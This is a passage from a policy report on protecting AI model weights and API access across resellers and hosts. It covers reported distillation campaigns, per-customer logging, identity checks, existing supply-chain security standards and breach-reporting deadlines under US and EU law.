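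The accused companies' role is in dispute. OpenAI attributed a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that one actor was behind the rest. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence. In July, the White House also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, but didn't explain the basis for the accusation. Moonshot denied that month that K3 came from distillation. After American security agencies issued a joint warning, China's commerce ministry rejected the US allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

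Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations. Outsiders can't check this without the underlying records. Both developers would also benefit commercially from tighter limits on their Chinese rivals. Their counts of accounts and requests come from their own systems and are probably more reliable than their claims about who was responsible. A reseller mostly needs the counts, to estimate how busy each account was.

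| Reported campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670, over an unstated period |
| Alibaba | 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 1,150 in six weeks, or 27 a day |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 in ten days |
| OpenAI's two days in July | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 in two days |

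Some accounts were surely much busier than these averages. But a single programmer can send 27 requests a day, so a typical account in the Alibaba campaign could have looked like an ordinary customer's. Jet Night's supplier, in contrast, averaged more than 17 calls a second. A cap tight enough to stop the copiers would make the service useless to honest customers.

### Logs and sub-resale

Comparing many accounts makes the copiers easier to recognise. Anthropic looks for prompts that recur thousands of times in slightly different forms across coordinated accounts, and for shared payment methods and matching timing. A reseller can do this for its own customers, and Google advises companies that offer models as a service to watch for such patterns, according to SecurityBrief UK. But a copier who spreads its accounts over ten resellers may not stand out at any of them. Only the developer can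 see the whole pattern, and it can't do so if each reseller sends all its customers' requests through one API key.

The reseller should therefore attach a customer code to every request, one that stays the same for each customer but doesn't reveal the name. The developer should be able to inspect a log of the time, customer code, model, network address and length of each request. If something looks wrong, the developer can ask the reseller who the customer is or suspend that code. The reseller may fear that the developer will use the logs to win over its best customers, so the contract should allow the logs to be used only for security. Keeping names out of the logs also makes it harder to poach customers.

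These logs don't include prompts, whose wording Anthropic partly relies on to detect copying. A developer can scan prompts that pass through its own API. On a platform such as Bedrock, where the developer can't see prompts or answers, the host would have to run the developer's detection software or look for the patterns itself. OpenAI plans to extend its protections to partner-hosted copies of its models, Tom's Hardware reports, and it worked with outside providers to close accounts during the July campaign. Copiers have a reason to choose the least protected host until all hosts have matching protections.

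Under a ban on unapproved sub-resale, a customer needs the developer's permission to sell its access to others. An approved sub-reseller gets its own key and takes on the same duties through a flow-down clause. Without this rule, all of a sub-reseller's customers appear in the logs under one code, which makes the logs much less useful.

A proxy service that registers under false names will ignore the ban, so the developer has to look for violations. The developer can buy a subscription from a seller with suspiciously low prices, send a request containing an unusual phrase, and search its records for that phrase to find the account in use. Test purchases are cheap, but each one uncovers only one account, and a network with 20,000 accounts can keep running after losing a few. Test purchases work better against a legitimate customer that quietly resells spare capacity, because that customer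 could lose its contract.

### The AI Cyber Defense Act

US law does not require resellers to watch for distillation. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. According to MeriTalk, NIST would have to begin within 180 days of enactment and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but the bill sets no deadline for developing them. The House science committee now has the bill.

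Harrigan told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that he fears rivals can stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost by copying their models. NIST would first have to distinguish such copying from the ordinary sharing on which open models depend. That may be the most useful part of the work, because a reseller can't enforce a ban on distillation if its contract doesn't distinguish between an attack and a customer's test that uses thousands of similar questions.

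Companies that sell or license AI systems could take part, so resellers would have a say. The bill excludes businesses from certain countries of concern, which Johnson lists as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. MeriTalk and *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (The Korea Times, 2026) also list Cuba. Even if Congress passed the bill, a reseller would have no new duties unless its contract referred to the standards. Representative Josh Gottheimer's September bill of the same name concerns a $100 million programme to give operators of critical infrastructure access to AI models, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026).

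### Identity checks

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed compulsory identity checks for a related business, the rental of computing power. Under the proposed rule, American cloud companies would verify who their foreign customers are and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would collect details such as the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and network addresses. A cloud company would have to stop dealing with a foreign reseller that failed to run proper checks.

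Comments on the proposal closed in April 2024, and no final rule is known to have followed, so foreign resellers have no duty under it. Readers can check for a final rule in the Federal Register. Another part of the proposal would have made cloud companies report foreign customers that train powerful AI models, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order it was based on. The identity checks are based on a separate order from January 2021.

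The rule might not have covered many API resellers even if it had taken effect. It applied to services that let customers run software they choose, whereas an API customer can only send requests to a model that someone else runs. A developer that wants its resellers to check customers' identities has to require it by contract.

Identity checks would make false accounts more expensive. Suppose a false identity that passes a simple check costs $5. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $120,000, which a company that trains large models can easily afford. If a stricter check raised the price to $100, the same accounts would cost $2.4 million, and replacing them after every ban would become a serious expense. Identity checks don't stop someone who uses a real customer's stolen key, so stricter ones might push more copiers towards stolen keys.

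The burden on honest resellers depends on whom they serve. At $50 per check, the reseller with 200 business customers would pay $10,000 once, and it probably knows most of them already. Even at $5 per check, a service with 100,000 individual users paying $10 a month would spend $500,000, half a month's revenue. It would also lose users who don't want to send a passport to a company they've barely heard of.

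Those users have good reasons to hesitate. Collecting identity documents makes a reseller a more attractive target for attackers, and a breach at Fireworks has already exposed Uber drivers' licence data. The checks also link legal names to prompts, which may concern an illness, a legal problem or a journalist's confidential source. People without standard documents may lose access. A specialist company can do the check and tell the reseller only whether the customer passed. The reseller then never stores the documents, but the specialist has to keep them safe or delete them.

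Checking every business customer seems justified, because it costs little and companies' registration details are usually public. Universal checks are harder to defend for individuals. Checking only those who spend the most would miss people copying the model, because each of their accounts is small. Evidence of coordination, such as many new accounts with the same payment card or nearly identical prompts, is a better reason to check an individual. Anthropic has strengthened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often. Access to a version with reduced safeguards should always require a full check, since one fraudulent customer could do serious harm with it.

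### Cutting off one customer

A reseller that discovers a stolen key or a fake customer must be able to block the affected customer's requests without disrupting other customers. Every few months, it should cut off a test customer that has several keys, time how long the cut-off takes, and confirm that other customers' requests still work. This is the same kind of test that the developer runs on a whole partner.

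The test should include the ways a thief could stay connected. Some systems cache the result of a key check, so a revoked key may still work for several minutes. Open sessions may also outlast the key that started them. An intruder may have created extra accounts, as one did in Mandiant's cases, disguised as an internal tool for saving on bills. These accounts still work after the original key is revoked, so the cut-off has to cover everything under the customer's code.

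The developer should be able to block a customer code itself if nobody at the reseller answers, for instance on a Sunday night. The contract should specify what evidence the developer needs to do this, because a mistaken block could stop a hospital's or a shop's service. A short suspension followed by a review is a fair compromise in most cases.

### Duties by tier

There is less published support for these duties than for protecting weights, and much of it is general advice from Google or descriptions of what developers do on their own systems. This section uses the illustrative tiers for access-only partners. Duties towards customers apply only to partners that have customers.

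| Duty | Failure it mainly addresses | Support | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer has a separate, short-lived key | Theft | Judgement | 1 to 3 |
| Keys work only for the necessary models and, where practical, from listed addresses | Theft | Google's general advice to minimise permissions, in TechRadar | 1 to 3 |
| Hard caps apply to the key, the customer and the partner | Theft | Judgement | 1 to 3 |
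| Switching on an unused AI service triggers an alarm | Theft | Google's advice, in TechRadar | 1 to 3 |
| Logs and job settings contain no secrets | Theft | Judgement | 1 to 3 |
| A separate vault holds pooled keys | Theft | Judgement | 2 and 3 |
| The partner verifies business customers, and individuals when accounts look coordinated | False customers, distillation | Anthropic's practice for some account types | 2 and 3 |
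| The developer can inspect usage logs with a code for each customer | Distillation | Google's advice to monitor API use, in SecurityBrief UK | 2 and 3 |
| Sub-resale requires the developer's approval | False customers, distillation | Judgement | 1 to 3 |
| The partner regularly tests cutting off one customer | All three | Judgement | 2 and 3 |

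## Using existing supply-chain security standards

A host that already sells to banks, shops or government agencies has usually accepted some security duties before an AI developer asks for any. Reusing these duties saves work, because the host can show a certificate it already has and the developer can write a shorter contract. But the standards were written mainly to protect things like card numbers and government documents, not model weights, so the developer has to work out which duties also cover its weights and add any that are missing.

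### Whom the general standards bind

| Standard | Who must comply | Who checks | How far down the chain it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161, on supplier risk | US federal agencies; companies only by contract | The organisation itself | As far as its suppliers' contracts do |
| NIST SP 800-171 with CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme | Pentagon contractors that hold protected information | The contractor itself, and sometimes the government | Every subcontractor that handles the information |
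| FedRAMP, for cloud services | Cloud companies that sell to US federal agencies | An independent assessor, then the government | The assessed service and the infrastructure under it |
| ISO/IEC 27001, on security management | Volunteers, and companies whose customers insist | An accredited certification body | Direct suppliers, and others through them |
| ISO/IEC 27036, on supplier relationships | Nobody, unless a contract refers to it | Usually nobody | Several levels, as advice |
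| SOC 2, an accountant's report on security | Volunteers, and companies whose customers insist | An independent accounting firm | Often only the company itself |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card standard | Companies that handle card data or can affect its security | An approved assessor, or the company itself | Each company supervises its own service providers |
| DORA, an EU regulation | Banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU | Financial supervisors | Technology suppliers, and subcontractors behind important services |

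A host with no government, payment-card or EU financial customers has none of these duties unless it accepts them in a contract.

### Choosing and supervising suppliers

SP 800-161, which NIST revised in 2022, is a guide for buyers. An organisation ranks its suppliers by the harm their failure could do, investigates them before signing, writes security terms into their contracts and keeps checking them afterwards. A developer could use this method on its partners' own suppliers, which are easy to overlook. The guide doesn't cover how a host should guard model weights, and there is no certification for it.

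Companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard. An accredited body audits the company every year and renews the certificate every three years. Five of the standard's 93 controls concern suppliers, including contract terms, regular reviews and the use of cloud services. However, the company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and it can leave out controls if it explains why. A host could hold a valid certificate that covers its head office and customer support but not the machines that hold the model weights. The developer should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the host applies (the statement of applicability), and check that both include those machines.

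ISO/IEC 27036 covers supplier relationships in more detail, with separate parts on hardware and software supply chains and on cloud services. It is a good checklist for drafting the contract, but a clause that only says the host will follow it would be hard to enforce, because much of the text is advice.

### Reports and authorisations from outside assessors

American technology companies often offer customers a SOC 2 report. For the report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, either on one date (Type 1) or over several months (Type 2). Every report covers security, but the company decides whether to include confidentiality, the category closest to protecting model weights.

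The report may contain little about the company's suppliers. Under the common "carve-out" method, the accountants leave out a supplier's controls and list the controls the company assumes the supplier has. A host that rents its servers might get a clean report based on the assumption that its cloud supplier guards the building, vets its staff and wipes old disks. The developer then also needs the cloud supplier's report, and somebody has to compare it with those assumptions line by line. Under the "inclusive" method, the accountants examine the supplier's controls too.

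A FedRAMP authorisation is more informative about the machines themselves. An independent assessor tests the cloud service against requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and the government reviews the results. The assessment covers everything inside a defined boundary, so model weights stored inside it benefit from many of the same controls as the government's data. But a host may run a government service and a separate commercial one, and the authorisation may cover only the first. A small host can build on an authorised platform and inherit some of its controls, such as guards and locks, but it remains responsible for its own software and staff. In 2025 FedRAMP began piloting a faster route that relies more on automated evidence, so a developer should ask which route the host took.

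### Flow-down in Pentagon contracts

American defence contracts have unusually explicit rules for passing security requirements down to subcontractors. SP 800-171 lists 110 security requirements for companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government-related information that isn't secret but that a law or policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. Pivot Point Security (2024) notes that the list has no explicit rules on vetting vendors. Instead, a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies to pass the requirements on. The main contractor must include the same clause in its contract with any subcontractor that will handle the protected information, and the subcontractor must do the same with its own suppliers. According to Secureframe, a compliance vendor, the clause imposes the 110 requirements, a duty to report incidents and a security standard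 for cloud services.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds a check before work starts. The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) bars officials from awarding a contract with CMMC requirements unless the company has passed an assessment at the required level and affirms that it still complies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Application to subcontractors* (2024) sets the minimum CMMC requirement for each subcontractor.

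| Information the subcontractor handles | What the main contract requires | What the subcontractor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only basic contract information | Any level | Level 1, self-assessed |
| CUI | Level 2, self-assessed | Level 2, self-assessed |
| CUI | Level 2, outside assessor | Level 2, outside assessor |
| CUI | Level 3, government assessor | Level 2, outside assessor |

The rule in the last row is a poor fit for model weights. It lets a subcontractor hold CUI at a lower security level than the main contractor, which may be reasonable if the subcontractor receives only a few drawings. But a subcontractor that receives a model's weights usually receives all of them, so a thief would gain as much by stealing from the subcontractor as from the main contractor. RAND's rule that suppliers should be as secure as the organisation they serve fits weights better.

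On 13 July 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required outside assessments from 10 November, according to its *About CMMC*. Contractors still assess themselves, and the government checks a selection. The DFARS clause, the 110 requirements and the cloud rules also remain in force, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) explains.

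The main complaint was cost. The head of a five-person company told a congressional hearing in November that preparing for and passing a Level 2 assessment would cost just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than half of over 1,100 responses to the Pentagon favoured the pause. The assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, conceded that this was unresolved. She also wants continuous checks instead of checks at a single point in time. By late October the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

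MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a summer survey by Redspin, 76.6% of subcontractors said their main contractor had told them nothing about the pause. Only 23.3% of main contractors were relaxing their requirements, and 39.5% hadn't decided. Redspin assesses contractors for CMMC, so it has a commercial interest in assessments continuing, but that doesn't obviously affect whether subcontractors remember being told. A developer that changes a security duty should make each partner confirm that it has told its own subcontractors.

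CMMC also depends on people knowing which information it covers. A manufacturer told the same hearing that the government marks too much as CUI, and that she can't remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing without making it useless to the supplier that heat-treats her metal. Weight files are easier to recognise, but a commercial developer's weights usually aren't CUI, because the developer neither made them for the government nor holds them on its behalf. A host could therefore pass the assessment while storing the developer's weights on a server outside the well-protected system that holds its CUI. A contract that relies on a host's CMMC status should say that the weights must stay inside the assessed system.

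### Payment cards and European banks

The payment-card standard is a private rule with almost the force of law. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks impose it through their contracts with banks, which impose it on shops and service providers. The networks can do this because hardly any shop can do without card payments. The developer of a closed model in high demand has similar power over hosts, but a small developer doesn't.

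Several of the payment-card rules would suit model partners with little change. A shop must keep a list of its service providers, investigate each one before signing, and check at least once a year that it still complies. Each provider acknowledges its responsibility in writing, and the two companies record which of them handles each requirement. The standard also covers providers that never see a card number but could affect the security of card data. An equivalent AI clause would cover a company that holds no weights but maintains a host's deployment software, and so could install a program that copies them.

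DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied since January 2025. It requires a bank's contract with a technology supplier to state where the supplier processes data, whether it may subcontract and how the bank gets its data back when the contract ends. If the service supports an important function, the bank must also have an exit plan and the right to inspect the supplier. A supplementary 2025 regulation requires the bank to decide which parts of such a service the supplier may subcontract, and on what conditions.

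These terms protect the bank and its customers, not the developer of a model the bank uses. They can conflict with the developer's interests, since a bank's right to inspect a host could expose the weights to more people. The developer's contract should let the host show inspectors its settings and logs without giving them access to the weights.

DORA also lets EU supervisors examine some of the most important partners that hold frontier model weights. In November 2025, EU authorities named 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, which makes them subject to direct oversight. The list includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud companies, all of which host Claude. However, the supervisors' concern is whether a failure at a supplier would disrupt finance, and the theft of a copy of a model would not interrupt any bank's service.

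### Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys. The rules will apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI under an agreement with the Pentagon, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The components to protect include model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used. The rules must cover theft, tampering, insider threats, supply chains, monitoring and incident reporting.

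Much of the design resembles the tiers suggested above for partners. Requirements should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could cause and should fit what each company does, so a company that only stores a model need not have the same duties as the one that trained it. The strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should protect them about as well as national security systems, the networks the government uses for purposes such as intelligence and military command. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, which gives it a reason to accept weaker requirements.

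The act leaves two gaps for hosting chains. First, it applies to AI that the Pentagon acquires, but it doesn't clearly settle whether the acquired system includes another copy of the same weights on a host that serves only private customers. Second, it covers companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon, and a host's cloud supplier usually has none. The supplier would have duties only if the Pentagon adds a flow-down rule extending them to suppliers. The Pentagon seems likely to add one, because Congress wants the framework to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible.

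Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules but asked for a status update by 16 June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). As far as public records show, the Pentagon had published neither the framework nor the update by late November, although the update goes to congressional committees and need not be public. The July pause has made the work harder, because the Pentagon is now rebuilding the scheme it is supposed to extend.

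Past experience suggests that the AI requirements will take years to start. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* estimates that provisions that need new procurement regulations can take two to four years or longer, which would mean late 2027 to late 2029 here. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020, and its first phase started almost six years later. At that pace, the AI requirements would start in late 2031. The Pentagon can move faster when it uses standard contract language instead of a new regulation. In October 2026 it issued contract language requiring language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, about ten months after the White House budget office called for it, and extended the considerations to subcontractors, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. That contract language does not cover the theft of model weights.

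Neighbouring provisions may produce useful material sooner. Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, by June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). For now, section 1513 gives hosts no specific duty that a developer could cite.

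### Voluntary guidance written for AI

The NSA and allied agencies updated their guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. The guidance treats outside services as a distinct risk because they can bring in weaknesses from their own suppliers. According to TechInformed, the contract terms it suggests include audit rights, separate cloud storage and an agreed division of responsibilities. It also advises buyers to identify subcontractors and ask for a list of the AI system's components. Most of this is written for buyers, who want to know that the model they receive is genuine. A developer has to adapt some of it to check that nobody has copied the model it sent.

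The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners have agreed on what such a component list should contain. Their list adds details of models, datasets, infrastructure and security measures to the software bill of materials, an inventory of the parts in a program. TechInformed notes that the guidance is voluntary and that US federal agencies don't have to obtain even ordinary software inventories from vendors. If a component such as LiteLLM were compromised, a developer with lists from all its hosts could quickly find which hosts use it. But the lists don't record how many copies of the weights exist or who can open them, so they can't replace the inventory of copies.

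The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers a broader set of controls in 18 areas, including supply chains and model security. It gives separate instructions to different kinds of provider, which makes it easier to divide duties between a developer and the companies that build on its model. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for providers to have an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes, and to assign somebody to correct each problem the assessors find. A host would have to follow the guidelines only if a customer or developer insisted. They would be a sensible base for Tier 2 and Tier 3 hosts, many of which already know the Alliance's cloud controls.

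The SL5 draft has much more detailed rules for weights. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on SP 800-53, so an organisation that already applies that catalogue can see what to add. They base their supplier rules on SP 800-161, asking for security terms in contracts with relevant subcontractors at every level and checks on suppliers two and three steps away. Outside engineers who develop components receive the same kind of sensitivity rating as the developer's own staff. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft this doesn't mean they endorse all of it.

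A host could not adopt the whole draft, because it describes a network with no outside connections and a host has to serve customers over the internet. Hosts would do better to borrow individual clauses, such as two-person approval or the outbound cap.

### One clause, three companies

Suppose a developer's contract requires the host to get approval before keeping any copy of the weights, and to impose the same duty on every subcontractor that stores or runs them. The host records its one approved copy and loads it onto servers rented from a cloud supplier. Every night, the supplier automatically backs up the servers' disks to a second region. This puts a complete copy of the weights in a building the developer doesn't know about, without anyone knowingly breaching a contract.

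The clause usually fails between the host and its cloud supplier. The supplier offers the same terms to all of its many thousands of customers. It may also say that it only rents out machines and so isn't a subcontractor. It doesn't know which disks contain weights, because it promises customers not to look. The developer generally can't sue the supplier for breaking the clause, because they have no contract with each other. The Coalition for Secure AI warns more broadly that the number of companies involved makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a failure.

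In November 2026 the defence manufacturers ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace paid $13 million to settle false-claims allegations, without admitting liability. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), one allegation was that from February 2023 to October 2024 they stored protected documents with a cloud company without making sure that it met the required standard. The flow-down rule applied to them, so the alleged failure was in not checking the next company in the chain. Fireworks' second intruder also came in through an outside cloud provider, although the terms between those two companies aren't public.

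The table follows three duties from the same invented contract.

| Duty | What the host can promise | What the cloud supplier's standard terms offer | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unapproved copies | It approves every copy it makes | Backups that a customer can switch off | Require the host to switch them off |
| Records of access to the weights | Logs from its own software | Logs of the host's actions, but not of all the supplier's staff | Make the weights unreadable to those staff |
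| Inspection by the developer | A visit by appointment | An auditor's report | Accept the report for Tiers 2 and 3, but not for Tier 4 |

Better wording closes some of these gaps. The contract can replace "subcontractor" with "any company on whose machines the weights are stored or can be decrypted", so that no one can argue that renting out servers doesn't count. The host should name each of these companies in advance and remain liable for what they do. For a Tier 4 model, the developer, host and cloud supplier should sign a single agreement, so that the developer can enforce the duties directly. The developer of a frontier model can probably insist on this, though a small host asking on its own behalf probably can't.

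Reducing what the cloud supplier holds is often easier than negotiating with it. If the developer keeps the master key and the host uses confidential computing, the supplier normally can't read the weights in the nightly backup or in memory. The clause on copies then matters much less, though the supplier still has to guard the building against physical attacks on the chips.

The duties also need a limit, and should apply in full only to companies with access to the readable weights or the keys. A host with 20 suppliers that each have 20 of their own has 400 second-tier suppliers, of which perhaps three could ever read the weights. Sending all 400 the same clause would mostly produce unread paperwork.

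### The minimum controls and the gaps

The general standards cover encryption, logging and staff checks reasonably well. Their largest gap is the lack of a cap on outbound traffic, because they protect data such as documents and card numbers, where a single leaked item can do harm and slowing a leak doesn't help much. Slowing the theft of a model can defeat it, since a thousandth of a weight file is nearly worthless. A company can meet ISO/IEC 27001's control against data leaks by scanning outgoing messages for sensitive text, but such a scan wouldn't recognise an encrypted piece of a model.

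Distillation is missing for a different reason. These standards are meant to keep intruders out, and the copier may be a paying customer.

| Minimum control | Closest existing rule | What the developer's contract has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | ISO/IEC 27001, on listing information and equipment | Every backup, checkpoint and tuned version |
| Two people approve each copy | SL5 draft | One approver from the developer |
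| Encrypted delivery and storage | SP 800-171, FedRAMP and PCI DSS | The developer holds the master key |
| Protected memory | SL5 draft | Which chips and software qualify today |
| Only approved programs run near the weights | SP 800-171, which also accepts a list of banned programs | The stricter option becomes compulsory |
| Cap on outbound traffic | SL5 draft, without a fixed rate | The rate, and who measures it |
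| No real weights on development machines | PCI DSS, which has a similar rule for live card numbers | The same rule for weights |
| Logs that the partner can't alter | SP 800-171 and PCI DSS, on protecting logs | A copy outside the partner's control |
| Staff vetting | SP 800-171 and ISO/IEC 27001; the SL5 draft grades it by access | The depth required in each tier |
| Deletion at the end | SP 800-171, on wiping disks; DORA, on returning data | A check against the inventory, including cloud backups |
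| Separate, short-lived keys | General access rules in ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS | One key per customer, and a maximum life |
| Hard caps on requests and spending | None of the general standards | The whole duty |
| Customer checks, usage logs by customer and limits on resale | None of the general standards | The whole duty |
| Timed test of cutting off a customer | SP 800-171, on testing incident response | A time limit and a live test account |
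| Duties pass to subcontractors | The DFARS clause, CMMC, SP 800-161 and the SL5 draft | A definition based on who can read the weights or keys |

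## Notice deadlines the law already sets

Deadlines for reporting a breach come largely from laws separate from the security standards, which mostly cover prevention. A single theft can trigger several deadlines at once. Hardly any law requires a host that loses a developer's weights to tell the developer. The AI laws mostly require the developer to report to a regulator, so a partner's duty to warn the developer comes from their contract or from general laws written for personal data, banks or essential services.

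### The deadlines side by side

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident | Without undue delay | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | The same | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days from awareness | Voluntary |
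| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | State Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | State AI oversight office | Safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | State emergency agency and attorney general | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Signed; reporting probably starts 1 January 2028 |
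| US Senate bill S. 5601 | Large Pentagon AI supplier | Defense Department | Acute national security risk | 72 hours | Proposed |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller of personal data | Data-protection authority | Personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours from awareness | In force; change proposed |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor of personal data | The controller | Any personal-data breach | Without undue delay | In force |
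| NIS2, the EU cybersecurity directive | Medium and large companies in listed sectors, including cloud services | National cybersecurity authority; customers in some cases | Significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, then a month for the final report | In force through national laws |
| DORA | EU financial company | Its financial supervisor | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | In force |
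| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited flaw, or severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Reporting duties started 11 September 2026 |
| Pentagon clause DFARS 252.204-7012 | Contractor or subcontractor | Defense Department | Cyber incident affecting protected information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours from discovery | In force |
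| FedRAMP | Authorised cloud provider | FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service | Suspected or confirmed incident | 1 hour from identification | Condition of authorisation |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Companies in 16 sectors, with exceptions | The cybersecurity agency CISA | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Final rule under review |
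| US bank rule | Bank's service provider | Each affected bank | Incident that disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, the service for four hours or more | As soon as possible | In force |

The deadlines start at different moments, so they can't be ranked by length alone. FedRAMP's one-hour deadline starts when the provider identifies even a suspected incident. A listed company in the United States has four business days to tell investors about a breach after deciding that it is material. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that this duty and the Pentagon's reporting duty would both continue after CIRCIA takes effect. A company may therefore have to report one incident several times.

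### What the AI laws require

The EU AI Act usually calls a model's developer its "provider". Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, but it sets no number of days for doing so. The act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

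The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A reasonable suspicion that their model was involved is enough to require a report.

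The five-day limit covers exfiltration of weights. The code defines this as access to, or transfer of, weights or associated assets from their secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor. An intruder's opening the files therefore seems to count, even if nobody can tell whether the intruder took a copy. This threshold is sensible for weights because a host that waited for proof of copying might never report.

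The initial report must include the dates of the incident, the chain of events that led to it, and the response to it. After a breach at a host, most of these facts are in the host's logs. The developer can state that it lacks some of them, but it must then update the report at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Signatories also agree to tell downstream companies, users and other third parties how to report incidents to the developer or the authorities. A host therefore knows whom to contact, but the code does not require it to report incidents. Some cloud companies have signed as developers, but their reporting commitments cover their own models, not the ones they host for others.

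California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. According to Mayer Brown (2025), unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Suppose a thief copies a model in March and uses it in October to attack a hospital, injuring a patient. The theft becomes reportable on this ground in October at the earliest, and only if someone connects the attack to the stolen copy. If a spy steals the model and nobody is hurt, the developer may never have to report the theft to California.

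Lawyers also differ on who California's 15-day deadline covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) assigns it to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute uses the wider term "frontier developer", which also covers smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold, so a small developer would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading. Neither reading includes a host that only runs the model.

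New York and Illinois also place their duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains. Only a handful of models exceed that figure today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The duties will therefore cover more developers, but they will cover hosts only if the hosts train such models themselves. Both states followed California's general approach, so a developer should check whether their definitions of an incident also require an injury. If they do, a theft that injures no one would not trigger the 72-hour deadline.

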